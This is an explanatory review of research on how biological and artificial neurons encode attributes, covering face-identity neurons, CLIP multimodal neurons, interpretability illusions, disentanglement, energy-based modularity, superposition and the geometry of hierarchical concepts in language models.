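Neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus are often described as representing specific people regardless of how they look in a picture. Some respond to more than one person, and earlier studies linked these responses to what the viewer knows about those people. A neuron that responds to both Bill and Hillary Clinton, for example, tracks a connection that does not depend on their faces. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* whether other neurons respond to several people because those people look alike.

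Twelve neurosurgical patients viewed 500 photographs, ten each of fifty celebrities, while electrodes recorded from their neurons. Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 met the criteria for an identity neuron. An identity neuron's responses had to differ significantly across the fifty people and, for at least one person, exceed the neuron's average by two standard deviations. Fifty-three responded to one person and 102 to several, with an average of about 2.5 people each. The index by category would not help explain these 102 neurons, because an idealised neuron that fires for three of the fifty people scores 0.92 regardless of which three they are.

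To measure appearance independently of the patients' brains, Cao and colleagues passed the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces. They used its activations to place each face on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. The network had no information about the celebrities' lives. For each neuron, they then looked for regions of the map with more firing than when the responses were shuffled among the photographs. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred people fell within one region. The faces in a region shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

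The figure of 42 comes from a somewhat lenient count, because Cao and colleagues mapped several layers of the network separately and counted a neuron if it qualified on any of the maps. Between 25 and 30 neurons qualified on any single map. They also report that the results hold in the network's full activation space, which matters because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances.

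Appearance and conceptual association are hard to separate, since people who are connected often look alike. Five patients rated how related and how similar in appearance each pair of celebrities was, and the two ratings correlated at 0.40 on average. Cao and colleagues therefore sorted 62 of the neurons by which factor could account for their preferred people. Appearance alone accounted for 16, conceptual association alone for 6, both for 21 and neither for 19. The last 19 may respond to an arbitrary mix of people, or to an attribute that nobody measured.

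Neurons that grouped people by appearance also began to respond earliest, 264 milliseconds after a face appeared. Those that grouped people by association began at 387 milliseconds, and those that responded to a single person began at 438 milliseconds. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a sequence in which the brain turns visual features into memories of individuals.

If a neuron tracks a region of face space, it should also respond to strangers' faces in that region. Cao and colleagues showed patients 144 unfamiliar faces and found 26 neurons with at least one of these faces in their region. On average, those neurons fired more for new faces inside the region than for new faces outside it (one-tailed p = 0.008). The effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, but familiarity can't explain it. In another experiment, which used computer-generated faces of no real person, 61 of 658 neurons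 had such a region.

These neurons didn't follow the axis code that Chang and Tsao found in monkeys. On an axis, a face can have any skin tone or lip shape as long as it has the right position on one combined dimension. To fall in a region, a face has to be close to the right values on several dimensions at once. A region is therefore more like a conjunction of attributes than a single attribute. A neuron that codes for a region still responds to several people, so the number of people who activate a neuron is a poor guide to how specific its code is.

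### Pictures and words for the same subject

The clearest artificial counterpart to these neurons comes from CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in different forms. OpenAI's own summary, *multimodal neurons*, gives the example of a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. OpenAI compares it to a "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name, but not to other names.

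An observer who labels images by what they show will find at least three meanings for the Spider-Man neuron, because an animal, a piece of text and a man in a costume have almost no visual features in common. But they share a subject, and CLIP may have learned to group them because captions for all three are likely to contain the word "spider". An attribute can thus be missing from the images an observer labels but present in another part of the training data, such as the captions.

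"Spider" is less obviously a single attribute than "red" is. Spider-Man is not a spider, and his connection to spiders depends on a name and a story. The Clinton neuron raises the same difficulty, because a marriage and a political career link two people without giving them a shared property that each would have alone. Both neurons could be described as detecting a theme or as storing learned associations between separate things, and the list of activating images is compatible with both. OpenAI also picked a striking neuron to illustrate its findings, so the example does not show how common such neurons are.

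### Attributes the observer lacks

An observer may also miss an attribute because they have no concept of it. Suppose a network monitors a container of gas and one of the network's directions tracks entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the gas's overall state. A researcher who hasn't studied thermodynamics notices that the activation along this direction rises as the gas gets warmer, and labels the direction "temperature". The activation then also rises when two different gases mix at constant temperature. The researcher concludes that the direction has two meanings, temperature and mixing, when it tracks only entropy.

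The two kinds of input can produce the same change in entropy. Suppose one mole each of two monatomic gases, such as helium and argon, are in neighbouring compartments of equal size at 300 kelvin. Removing the partition lets each gas spread into twice the volume and raises the total entropy by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. Heating the gases to 476 kelvin with the partition in place raises it by 3R ln(476/300), which is also about 11.5 joules per kelvin. The direction should therefore respond equally to mixing the gases at constant temperature and to heating them separately by 176 degrees.

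The right concept also predicts how the direction will respond to cases not on the list. For example, entropy rises when an ideal gas expands into a vacuum, which involves neither heating nor mixing. If the direction tracks entropy, its activation should rise in this case too, but there is no reason to expect that if it merely combines "warm" with "mixed".

The multiplication example uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight segments, so some neurons will depend only on x + y and others only on x − y. Researchers think small networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, compute part of the answer this way.

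Consider the input pairs (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Each pair sums to 6, so a neuron that depends on x + y gives the same output for all three. Their products are 5, 5 and 9, so the neuron doesn't track the product either. The neurons for x − y supply the missing information, since the differences are 4, −4 and 0. The identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 then gives (36 − 16)/4 = 5 for the first two pairs and (36 − 0)/4 = 9 for the third.

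The neuron's real feature may be x + y, in which case it appears to have two meanings only because we describe it in terms of x and y separately. But x and y are the network's inputs, and observers often want a description in terms of the inputs. The pair (3, 3) gives some reason to prefer the sum. The neuron fires as strongly for (3, 3) as for (5, 1), even though neither 3 is large. "Large x + y" predicts this, but "large x or large y" does not.

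Everyday vocabulary can have the same effect as a gap in someone's knowledge of physics. A speaker of a language with unrelated words for a garden gate and a vehicle gate might well conclude that a "gate" neuron has two meanings, whereas an English speaker would see one.

Saying that we lack a concept for the shared attribute is risky, because the same could be said of any list of inputs. Suppose that a neuron in a language model fires on erotic stories and on recipes. It might track sensual pleasure, or it might track words like "cream", which occur in both. Both hypotheses fit these examples, so testing them requires new text, such as a description of a warm bath, which fits only the first, or instructions for applying sun cream, which fit only the second. Proposing "an attribute that nobody has named yet" explains little unless it also leads to predictions like these.

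### Neurons that look simpler than they are

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and see a single meaning where there isn't one. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences in one dataset that strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a simple concept. When they repeated the experiment on the same model with a different dataset, the neuron's apparent meaning changed. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts found on different datasets as entirely unrelated.

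Among the coloured shapes, the neuron in the last row of the table fires for red circles, red triangles, blue squares and blue stars. An observer whose dataset contains only circles and triangles will see it fire for every red object and nothing else. Its index by colour is 1, so it looks like a perfect red neuron. An observer whose dataset contains only squares and stars will find a perfect blue neuron. Both have measured correctly, but neither "red" nor "blue" describes the neuron's response to all sixteen objects.

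Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions by how widely their meaning holds. Along a global concept direction, more activation means more of the concept for any input. Along a dataset-level direction, this holds only for inputs from a particular dataset, and along a local direction, it holds only within a limited region of the activation space. In the example, the neuron is a dataset-level direction for red in one collection and for blue in the other, but it is not a global direction for either color.

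If a neuron's meaning seems to change between datasets, its original label was wrong or too narrow, but this does not show that the neuron mixes its inputs arbitrarily. For example, the entropy direction would look like a temperature detector in a dataset of gases being heated and like a mixing detector in a dataset of gases being combined. Bolukbasi and colleagues are similarly cautious, and conclude that neurons that seem to encode one simple concept in fact encode "something far more complex".

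Monkey face cells have a version of this problem. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, researchers recorded the cells' responses to a large set of faces and other objects, and estimated each cell's preferred axis separately for faces and for objects. The two estimates were uncorrelated, though they should have agreed if each cell had one fixed axis. The axes estimated from objects consistently pointed towards the part of the space that contains faces, which is useful for detecting that something is a face. The axes estimated from faces were more varied, as expected if they helped to tell individuals apart.

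A cell's axis for faces also matched its axis for objects only at first, then switched to a different one about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. The same cell can therefore help detect a face and, a moment later, help identify it. Averaging over the whole response would blend the two axes into one that may not describe the cell's response at any moment. A single axis may not be enough to describe a cell, because the attribute it tracks can depend on both the kind of image and when the response is measured.

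More varied data gives some protection against mistaking a local meaning for a general one. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, or word piece, in a language model's output. It argues that these neurons are less prone to the BERT illusion because they should predict the same token whatever the context. The prompts also came from The Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and each set of prompts drew on at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion can return if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, because the top examples will then all be of that kind. The study also did not examine lower activations, where a neuron could have a different meaning even if its meaning is consistent at the highest ones.

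## Why does training produce reusable attributes, and when does each get its own neuron?

The input to Hinton's family-tree network did not mark a person's generation or nationality, yet training produced a unit for each. This required the network to represent the two attributes along separate directions that lined up with neurons. Directions can be separate without lining up with neurons, as the rotated pair "red plus circle" and "red minus circle" showed. The tasks and the data mostly determine whether attributes get separate directions. Whether those directions line up with neurons depends on the non-linearity, on whether training penalises activity, and partly on chance.

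### Many tasks that depend on the same attributes

A network trained on a single task can discard whatever that task does not require. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) varied the number of tasks to see when a network keeps the underlying attributes in a reusable form. Their inputs had five continuous attributes, like the colour and shape of a berry. An initial network scrambled these into a code of nearly 200 dimensions, in which only about 4 per cent of units were active for any one input and units tended to respond to specific combinations of attributes. A second network received the scrambled code and learned to answer several yes-or-no questions about each input at once. The answer to each question depended on which side of a flat boundary the input lay, with each boundary set at a random angle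 through the five-dimensional space of attributes.

To test for reuse, Johnston and Fusi trained a linear classifier to answer a new question using inputs from one half of the attribute space, then tested it on the other half. When the network had trained on only one question, its representation had collapsed onto a single line and the classifier failed to generalise. With eight questions, the classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate on the unseen half. In a stricter test, a linear regression predicted an attribute's exact value in the unseen half with an r² above 0.8 when the network had trained on nine questions, although that training used only yes-or-no answers.

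For each input, the correct answers to fifteen questions form a list of fifteen numbers, but all of them depend on weighted sums of the same five attributes, so the lists vary mainly along about five dimensions. In general, P questions about D attributes need about min(P, D) dimensions. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, strengthens whatever part of the representation helps produce the answers, so these shared dimensions come to dominate the layer.

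The attributes emerged even when every layer was as wide as the input, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the result. The network could have passed the scrambled input along unchanged, because a linear readout could already compute the answers to such questions from it.

The questions do need to have something in common. Johnston and Fusi also divided each attribute into two or three intervals, which cut the space into 32 or 243 boxes, and randomly assigned each box a "yes" or "no". The answers to one such question barely help predict the answers to another, so no small set of dimensions is useful for all of them, and networks trained only on these questions did not recover the attributes. When the network also learned fifteen of the original questions, it still represented the attributes strongly, even with more than 45 random questions in the training.

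*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar effect in recurrent networks, which process an input over time. A decoder trained on three quadrants of the attribute space predicted the attributes in the fourth with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 in the three it was trained on. This held when the tasks together covered the whole space. If no task depends on an attribute, training doesn't encourage the network to represent it in this way, which fits the fact that Hinton's network had no unit for the first person's sex.

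### Varied combinations in the data

Even if a task calls for two attributes, the training data may not lead the network to separate them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 to name two attributes of each picture, such as colour and shape. Each attribute had n possible values, and the training pictures paired each value with only k values of the other attribute. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, the network would see eight of the sixteen coloured shapes in training. The test pictures showed the remaining combinations.

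With three values and two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen but often failed on new ones. Accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by around 78 per cent, although accuracy for orientation in another dataset fell by only 3 per cent. Uselis and colleagues also found that accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 per cent with four times as many training pictures. However, that comparison used k = 1, where each colour appears with only one shape. A network can then name the colour from the shape, which gives the right answer in training however many pictures of the same kind are added. Their evidence for diversity is stronger in another experiment, where generalisation improved when they increased the number of values and combinations but kept the size of the dataset fixed.

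They then measured how linearly the networks represented the attributes. They added a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape and checked how much of the variation in the networks' own vectors these sums explained (R²).

| Share of combinations in training | Attributes a linear probe can read, given examples of every combination | Structure of the code | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
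| Up to about 10% | Under 80% correct | Entangled | Near chance |
| About 25–75% | Nearly all | Partly linear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Nearly all | R² above 0.8, colour and shape directions nearly perpendicular | Over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, a probe can read both attributes almost perfectly, but the network still makes many mistakes on new combinations. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of reuse, as it was for the local code with sixteen neurons. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test pictures to choose the best version of each network.

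They prove that a linear classifier needs very few examples when the code is exactly additive, meaning that every object's vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector. If these vectors are as independent as the sums allow, training on two combinations per value is enough for the classifier to get every other combination right. As with Thorpe's eight-neuron code, what the classifier learns about a shape in one colour carries over to the other colours. The proof shows that such a code is sufficient for generalisation, but not that it is necessary.

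Large pretrained models only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated colour and shape vectors in models such as CLIP and DINOv2, using two combinations per value, and then used the vectors to classify unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy for some attributes, but no model did so for all. One reason may be that many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

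### Attributes in word statistics

Text doesn't label words with attributes such as gender. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains how directions for such attributes can arise solely from which words appear near each other. It starts from the analogy in which the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen".

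In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute independently influences which words appear near it. M(i, j) compares how often words i and j occur near each other with how often they would by chance. It is a product with one factor for each attribute. For example, suppose the attributes are "royal" and "male", and two words get a factor of 1.5 for each attribute they agree on and 0.5 for each they differ on.

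| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M with "king" | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| M with "queen" | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Going from "king" to "queen" divides M by three in the top row and multiplies it by three in the bottom row, and so does going from "man" to "woman". Logarithms turn these equal ratios into equal differences, so log M changes by the same vector in both cases.

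The logarithm also turns the product over attributes into a sum, so the table of log M has rank at most d + 1. With eight attributes, for example, nine dimensions are enough to describe all 256 words, and every analogy is exact. If word vectors approximate M itself, analogies work well only under narrower conditions, because the later dimensions of M represent products of attributes, which is closer to a conjunction code.

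Korchinski and colleagues tested both kinds of vectors on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a benchmark of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from log M completed more analogies than vectors built from M. The model also explains an earlier observation that analogies still work after the word pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen", are removed. The direction for gender comes from the whole vocabulary, so no single pair matters much. The model relies heavily on the assumption that attributes act independently, but the analogies still worked when Korchinski and colleagues added noise and deleted most of the possible words. The theory covers simple word embeddings, not the internal layers of a language model.

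### Why the dimensions add instead of multiplying

Representing attributes separately also saves a lot of space. Suppose a screen hides one of the sixteen coloured shapes. A full description of an observer's uncertainty needs a probability for each object, which is fifteen free numbers because the probabilities sum to one. If colour and shape are independent, three numbers for colour and three for shape are enough, because the observer can multiply a colour's probability by a shape's to get the probability of each object. For N independent attributes with m values each, the observer needs N(m − 1) numbers instead of m^N − 1.

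Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use this saving. They ran five random processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The network received only the tokens, without any indication that each combined five outputs. To predict the next token, it had to track what the sequence implied about each process's hidden state. Each state is three-dimensional, so a joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas a factored one varies in 5 × 2 = 10.

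After training, eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. A joint representation would have 242 dimensions and need 135 of them to reach 95 per cent. The main network was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the full joint representation, but a network 480 wide gave similar results. The directions for different processes were also close to perpendicular. They took up 14 dimensions in total when measured one process at a time, and 12 when measured together.

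Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that a factored representation would lose information. A token that fits badly with what one process was likely to do is probably random, so it carries less information about the other processes too. Beliefs about the processes are therefore no longer independent, as a factored representation assumes. Even so, at every noise level the networks first compressed their representation to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded it and made better predictions.

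Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring. But the factored part may account for most of the avoidable error, in which case gradient descent would learn it first without any special preference for it. Small recurrent networks closely matched the transformers, while larger ones spread their activity over more dimensions. All the data were synthetic, and the extension to large language models is a conjecture.

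None of these results explains why an attribute would get its own neuron. Johnston and Fusi's questions had boundaries at random angles, so they did not favor aligning any one attribute with a single neuron's axis. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, rotating all the word vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged. The transformers represented each process in a two-dimensional subspace, which could lie at any angle to the individual coordinates.

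### Why neurons are special directions

In a purely linear network, having one neuron per attribute is no better than having neurons that carry any rotated mixture of the attributes. Rotating a layer's activations and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read them changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights.

A non-linearity that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. A ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the original activations by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result now depends on the position of the axes, but this alone does not put attributes on them.

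In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) propose that attributes align with neurons because firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy. The simplest case has two attributes, x and y, spread uniformly over the square from −1 to 1. A code's energy use is defined as the mean squared activation, summed over its neurons.

A neuron that tracks x can't output negative values, so it needs a constant, or bias, that raises the lowest value of x to zero. Its output is then x + 1. The mean square of this output is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. A second neuron for y has the same mean square, so the total is 8/3.

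The 45-degree mixture uses (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, each of which also has a variance of 1/3. But x + y and x − y can both fall to −2, so each neuron needs a bias of 2/√2 = √2. Its mean square is then 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, for a total of 14/3 across the two neurons. The mixture holds the same information, but each neuron needs a larger bias because both attributes can reach their extremes together.

Now suppose x and y are spread uniformly over the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, so they are never extreme together. Their variance falls to 1/6. Either attribute can still reach −1 on its own, so separate neurons need the same bias as before, and their cost is 2(1/6 + 1) = 7/3. But x + y never falls below −1, so a bias of 1/√2 is enough for the mixture, and its cost is 2(1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3. A disc of radius 1 lies between the two cases.

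| Values of x and y that occur | Cost with one neuron per attribute | Cost of the 45-degree mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 |
| Disc | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Diamond | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version of the first row. For independent attributes with equal, symmetric ranges, the non-negative linear code with the lowest penalty for a given total variance has no neuron that mixes attributes. In simulations with six attributes, networks needed non-negative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights to learn a separate neuron for each attribute. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not have the same effect. In deep networks that had to undo a non-linear distortion of the attributes, only the later layers separated them.

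In a correction to the paper, Whittington and colleagues add that their theorem about predicting observed data holds only for codes in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum of attributes plus a bias. Neurons with a ReLU can do without the bias. One neuron outputs the positive part of (x + y)/√2, another outputs the size of its negative part, and a second pair does the same for (x − y)/√2. On the square, this mixed code has an energy of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same total size. A code with one pair for x and one for y has the same energy. In both codes, the squared outputs of each pair add up to the square of the value the pair encodes, and rotating x and y into the mixtures doesn't change the sum of those squares. Minimizing energy therefore doesn't favor separate attributes over mixtures when neurons are paired this way, so the evidence that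 ReLU networks tend to separate attributes is experimental.

### Which combinations have to occur

The square and the diamond differ in range: the diamond lacks the corners where both attributes are extreme. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, work out exactly when missing combinations make mixing cheaper in a linear code. For two uncorrelated attributes, mixing saves energy if

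b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is the bias that the mixed neuron needs, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases that its two parts would need on their own. In the example, the parts x/√2 and y/√2 each need 1/√2, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 2 on the square and 1/2 on the diamond.

The condition also has a geometric form. If x and y are uncorrelated and both run from −1 to 1, separate neurons are best when the smallest convex shape around the data encloses the circle of radius 1. If the data fill a square and all four corners are trimmed equally, mixed neurons become better once the cuts pass the lines |x| + |y| = √2 (about 1.41), which removes about 17 per cent of the square. The full theorem covers any number of attributes and adds a term for correlations. In one test by Dorrell and colleagues, deleting a single data point at a corner changed the best code from separate to mixed.

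Attributes can thus be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons, as long as all the extreme combinations sometimes occur. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with a ReLU network that saw an image with one bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. The network developed separate neurons for the two answers only when training penalised activity and weights. Removing corner combinations from the data produced mixed neurons, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than removing the corners.

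The theory may explain a discrepancy between two studies of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. In one study, rewards stayed in fixed places during a day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, animals alternated between rewards in specific places and rewards scattered at random, and the cells still tracked position alone. Position and reward were correlated in both studies, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on varying mixtures of rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with random rewards. The networks kept separate neurons for position and reward until every room had fixed rewards.

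In another simulation, a network kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third had several meanings, because its position correlates with those of the other two. The entropy direction also seemed to have several meanings because the observer's list of attributes was incomplete.

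It is unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary networks. ReLUs make activations non-negative, and many networks train with a penalty on weights. But in Dorrell and colleagues' analysis, the penalty on activity determines whether attributes get separate or mixed neurons, and standard training often has no explicit penalty on activity. The theory also requires the code to preserve every attribute perfectly, so a combination that occurs once in a million inputs counts as much as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network that can trade some accuracy for lower activity ignores very rare combinations.

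### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Machine-learning researchers often call a code disentangled when each of its neurons tracks a single attribute. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can learn such codes from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

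If two attributes x and y are independent and have the same normal distribution with mean zero, then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent and have that distribution. Both pairs describe the data equally well, so more data will never reveal which pair a person would recognise as the real attributes. The disc in the table has the same rotational symmetry, which is why the table gives 5/2 for both codes.

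The theory of Whittington and colleagues is compatible with this result because it makes the required kind of assumptions about both the model and the data. It assumes that the model has non-negative activations and that training penalises activity. It also assumes that the attributes in the data are independent, though Dorrell and colleagues relax this to require only that their joint range be sufficiently rectangular. Labels provide another kind of information. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers with labels for both colour and shape, and Johnston and Fusi's questions all depended on the five attributes.

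Locatello and colleagues also compared existing methods and found that they could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentangled codes also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. This need not contradict Johnston and Fusi, whose networks learned new questions from few examples. Johnston and Fusi measured whether attributes had consistent directions, not whether they had their own neurons, and a linear readout works as well on a rotated code as on an aligned one. A longer version of the Locatello study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, which may explain some of the conflict between studies.

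### Mixing by chance

A neuron can also end up with several attributes even when mixing them saves neither space nor energy. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, they studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own perpendicular direction. The random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several features by chance. A penalty that encourages sparse activity, or noise in the activations, can then keep those features on the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

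Such collisions can be common even when neurons far outnumber features. For a rough estimate, suppose each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair shares a neuron with probability 1/m. Eight features on eight neurons produce 3.5 shared pairs on average, and the chance that all eight land on different neurons is only 0.24 per cent. A thousand features on ten thousand neurons produce about 50 shared pairs on average. To keep the expected number of collisions constant, the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of features.

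Spare neurons therefore do not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. The survey argues that polysemantic neurons alone are not enough evidence for superposition, which also requires showing that feature directions are not perpendicular and that a specified decoder can recover the features. Recovering more features than there are neurons would support the stronger claim that the network represents more than its width allows.

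*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a different possibility for language models, that the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may track the word itself, even though it seems to have two meanings. The paper notes that earlier studies of polysemanticity, including the work on chance collisions, had not checked for this.

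Retraining could help distinguish some of these causes. Collisions that depend on the initial weights should join different attributes when those weights change. Mixing that saves energy should join the same attributes each time, because it depends on which combinations the data lack, and adding neurons should not remove it. Superposition due to a shortage of dimensions should decline as the layer gets wider.

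## How do language and vision models arrange general and specific concepts?

A network can reuse the vector for a general concept (the parent), such as "animal", to build the vector for each more specific concept (a child), such as "bird". It does this by adding the child's variation vector, which equals the child's vector minus the parent's. The parent and child can't vary independently, because every bird is an animal, unlike the colour and shape of a red square, which a network can represent as the sum of two unrelated parts.

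Suppose that the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), and that three kinds of animal have the vectors

dog = (2, 2, 0), eagle = (2, −1, 1.73), trout = (2, −1, −1.73)

The vectors for dogs, eagles and trout each contain the animal vector unchanged, plus a variation perpendicular to it. A unit that reads the first coordinate outputs 2 for all three, and 0 for oaks if plants use other dimensions. Like the red neuron in the coloured shapes example, it tracks a single attribute, being an animal, in inputs that otherwise differ.

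The right angle keeps the two parts separate. If the variation for "dog" also pointed partly along the first coordinate, the unit would fire more for dogs than for eagles, and strengthening "animal" would also favour dogs over other animals. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives this arrangement from a definition of what it means for a vector to represent a concept, then looks for it in two language models.

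### What makes a vector represent a concept

A language model turns the text so far into a context vector λ. It has an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y, and gives that token a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Only dot products between the two kinds of vector affect the output, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles among the unembedding vectors.

For example, suppose two pairs of tokens have unembedding vectors that differ by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we triple the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by three, all the probabilities stay the same. But the differences become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.8. Anyone who claims that two concepts are at right angles therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

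Park and colleagues take their coordinates from earlier work by three of them, which defined a "causal inner product". Under this inner product, concepts that can vary freely have perpendicular vectors. The language of the output and the sex of the person it describes are an example, because a model can change either one without changing the other. They estimate suitable coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors:

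g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Over the whole vocabulary, the new vectors g(y) have equal variance in every direction. A matching change to the context vectors keeps every probability the same. Context vectors and unembedding vectors can then share one space. In that space, the direction that makes the model favour "queen" over "king" is the same as the direction from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen".

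The earlier work could define a concept only through such pairs of words. "Animal" has no natural opposite to pair it with, so Park and colleagues use a broader definition. A vector represents a concept if adding any positive multiple of it to any context vector

- raises the probability that the output has the concept, and
- leaves unchanged the probabilities of all concepts that either vary freely with it or fall under it.

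One concept falls under another if its set of words is a subset of the other's. Adding a concept's vector must not change the relative probabilities of the concepts under it, which is a new requirement. If adding the vector for "animal" made mammals more likely relative to birds, the vector would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

So far the definition fixes only a direction, because any positive multiple of a suitable vector is also suitable. To add and subtract concepts, Park and colleagues also need a length, which they get from a theorem about dot products. Adding a vector v to the context changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). If v represents "animal", it must not change the odds of "cat" against "dog", because both are animals. "Cat" and "dog" must therefore have the same dot product with v, as must all other animals. By the same reasoning,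 all words that aren't animals must share one dot product with v. The dot product must be higher for animals, because v must raise the odds of any animal against any non-animal.

The words' dot products with v can take only two values. Moving the origin of the space makes the lower value zero. If v has length one, the higher value is a positive number b, and Park and colleagues give the concept's vector the length b. If several vectors qualify, they choose the one with the largest b. In the example, dog, eagle and trout all have a dot product of 2 with the unit vector along the first axis, so the vector for "animal" has length 2.

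Exactly equal values are the ideal case. After training, Park and colleagues expect the values for animals to scatter around b and those for other words around zero, with a spread that is small compared with b.

### Right angles between levels

Once concepts have lengths as well as directions, the definition implies four kinds of right angle.

| First vector | Perpendicular to | Example |
|---|---|---|
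| Parent | Child minus parent | animal ⊥ bird − animal |
| Parent | Difference between two of its children | animal ⊥ bird − mammal |
| Difference between two general concepts | Difference between two children of one of them | animal − plant ⊥ bird − mammal |
| Child minus parent | Grandchild minus child | bird − animal ⊥ eagle − bird |

The proof of the first relation starts with how adding the vector "bird − animal" changes each word's score. It raises the scores of all birds equally (if "bird" is longer than "animal"), lowers the scores of all other animals equally and doesn't change the scores of other words. The vector therefore represents the contrast between birds and other animals. Because this contrast is within the category "animal", the definition requires that adding the animal vector not change the odds of a bird against another animal. Those odds would change if "animal" and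 "bird − animal" were not perpendicular under the causal inner product, so the two vectors must be perpendicular.

The second relation follows by subtraction, because "animal" is perpendicular to both "bird − animal" and "mammal − animal". The third also requires "plant" to be perpendicular to "bird − mammal". It is, because making the output more plant-like should not affect the choice between a bird and a mammal. The fourth follows from Pythagoras' theorem. By the first relation, the squared length of "bird − animal" is the squared length of "bird" minus that of "animal", and similar equations hold for "eagle − bird" and "eagle − animal". The squared lengths of "bird − animal" and "eagle − bird" therefore add up to that of "eagle − animal", so the three vectors form a right-angled triangle.

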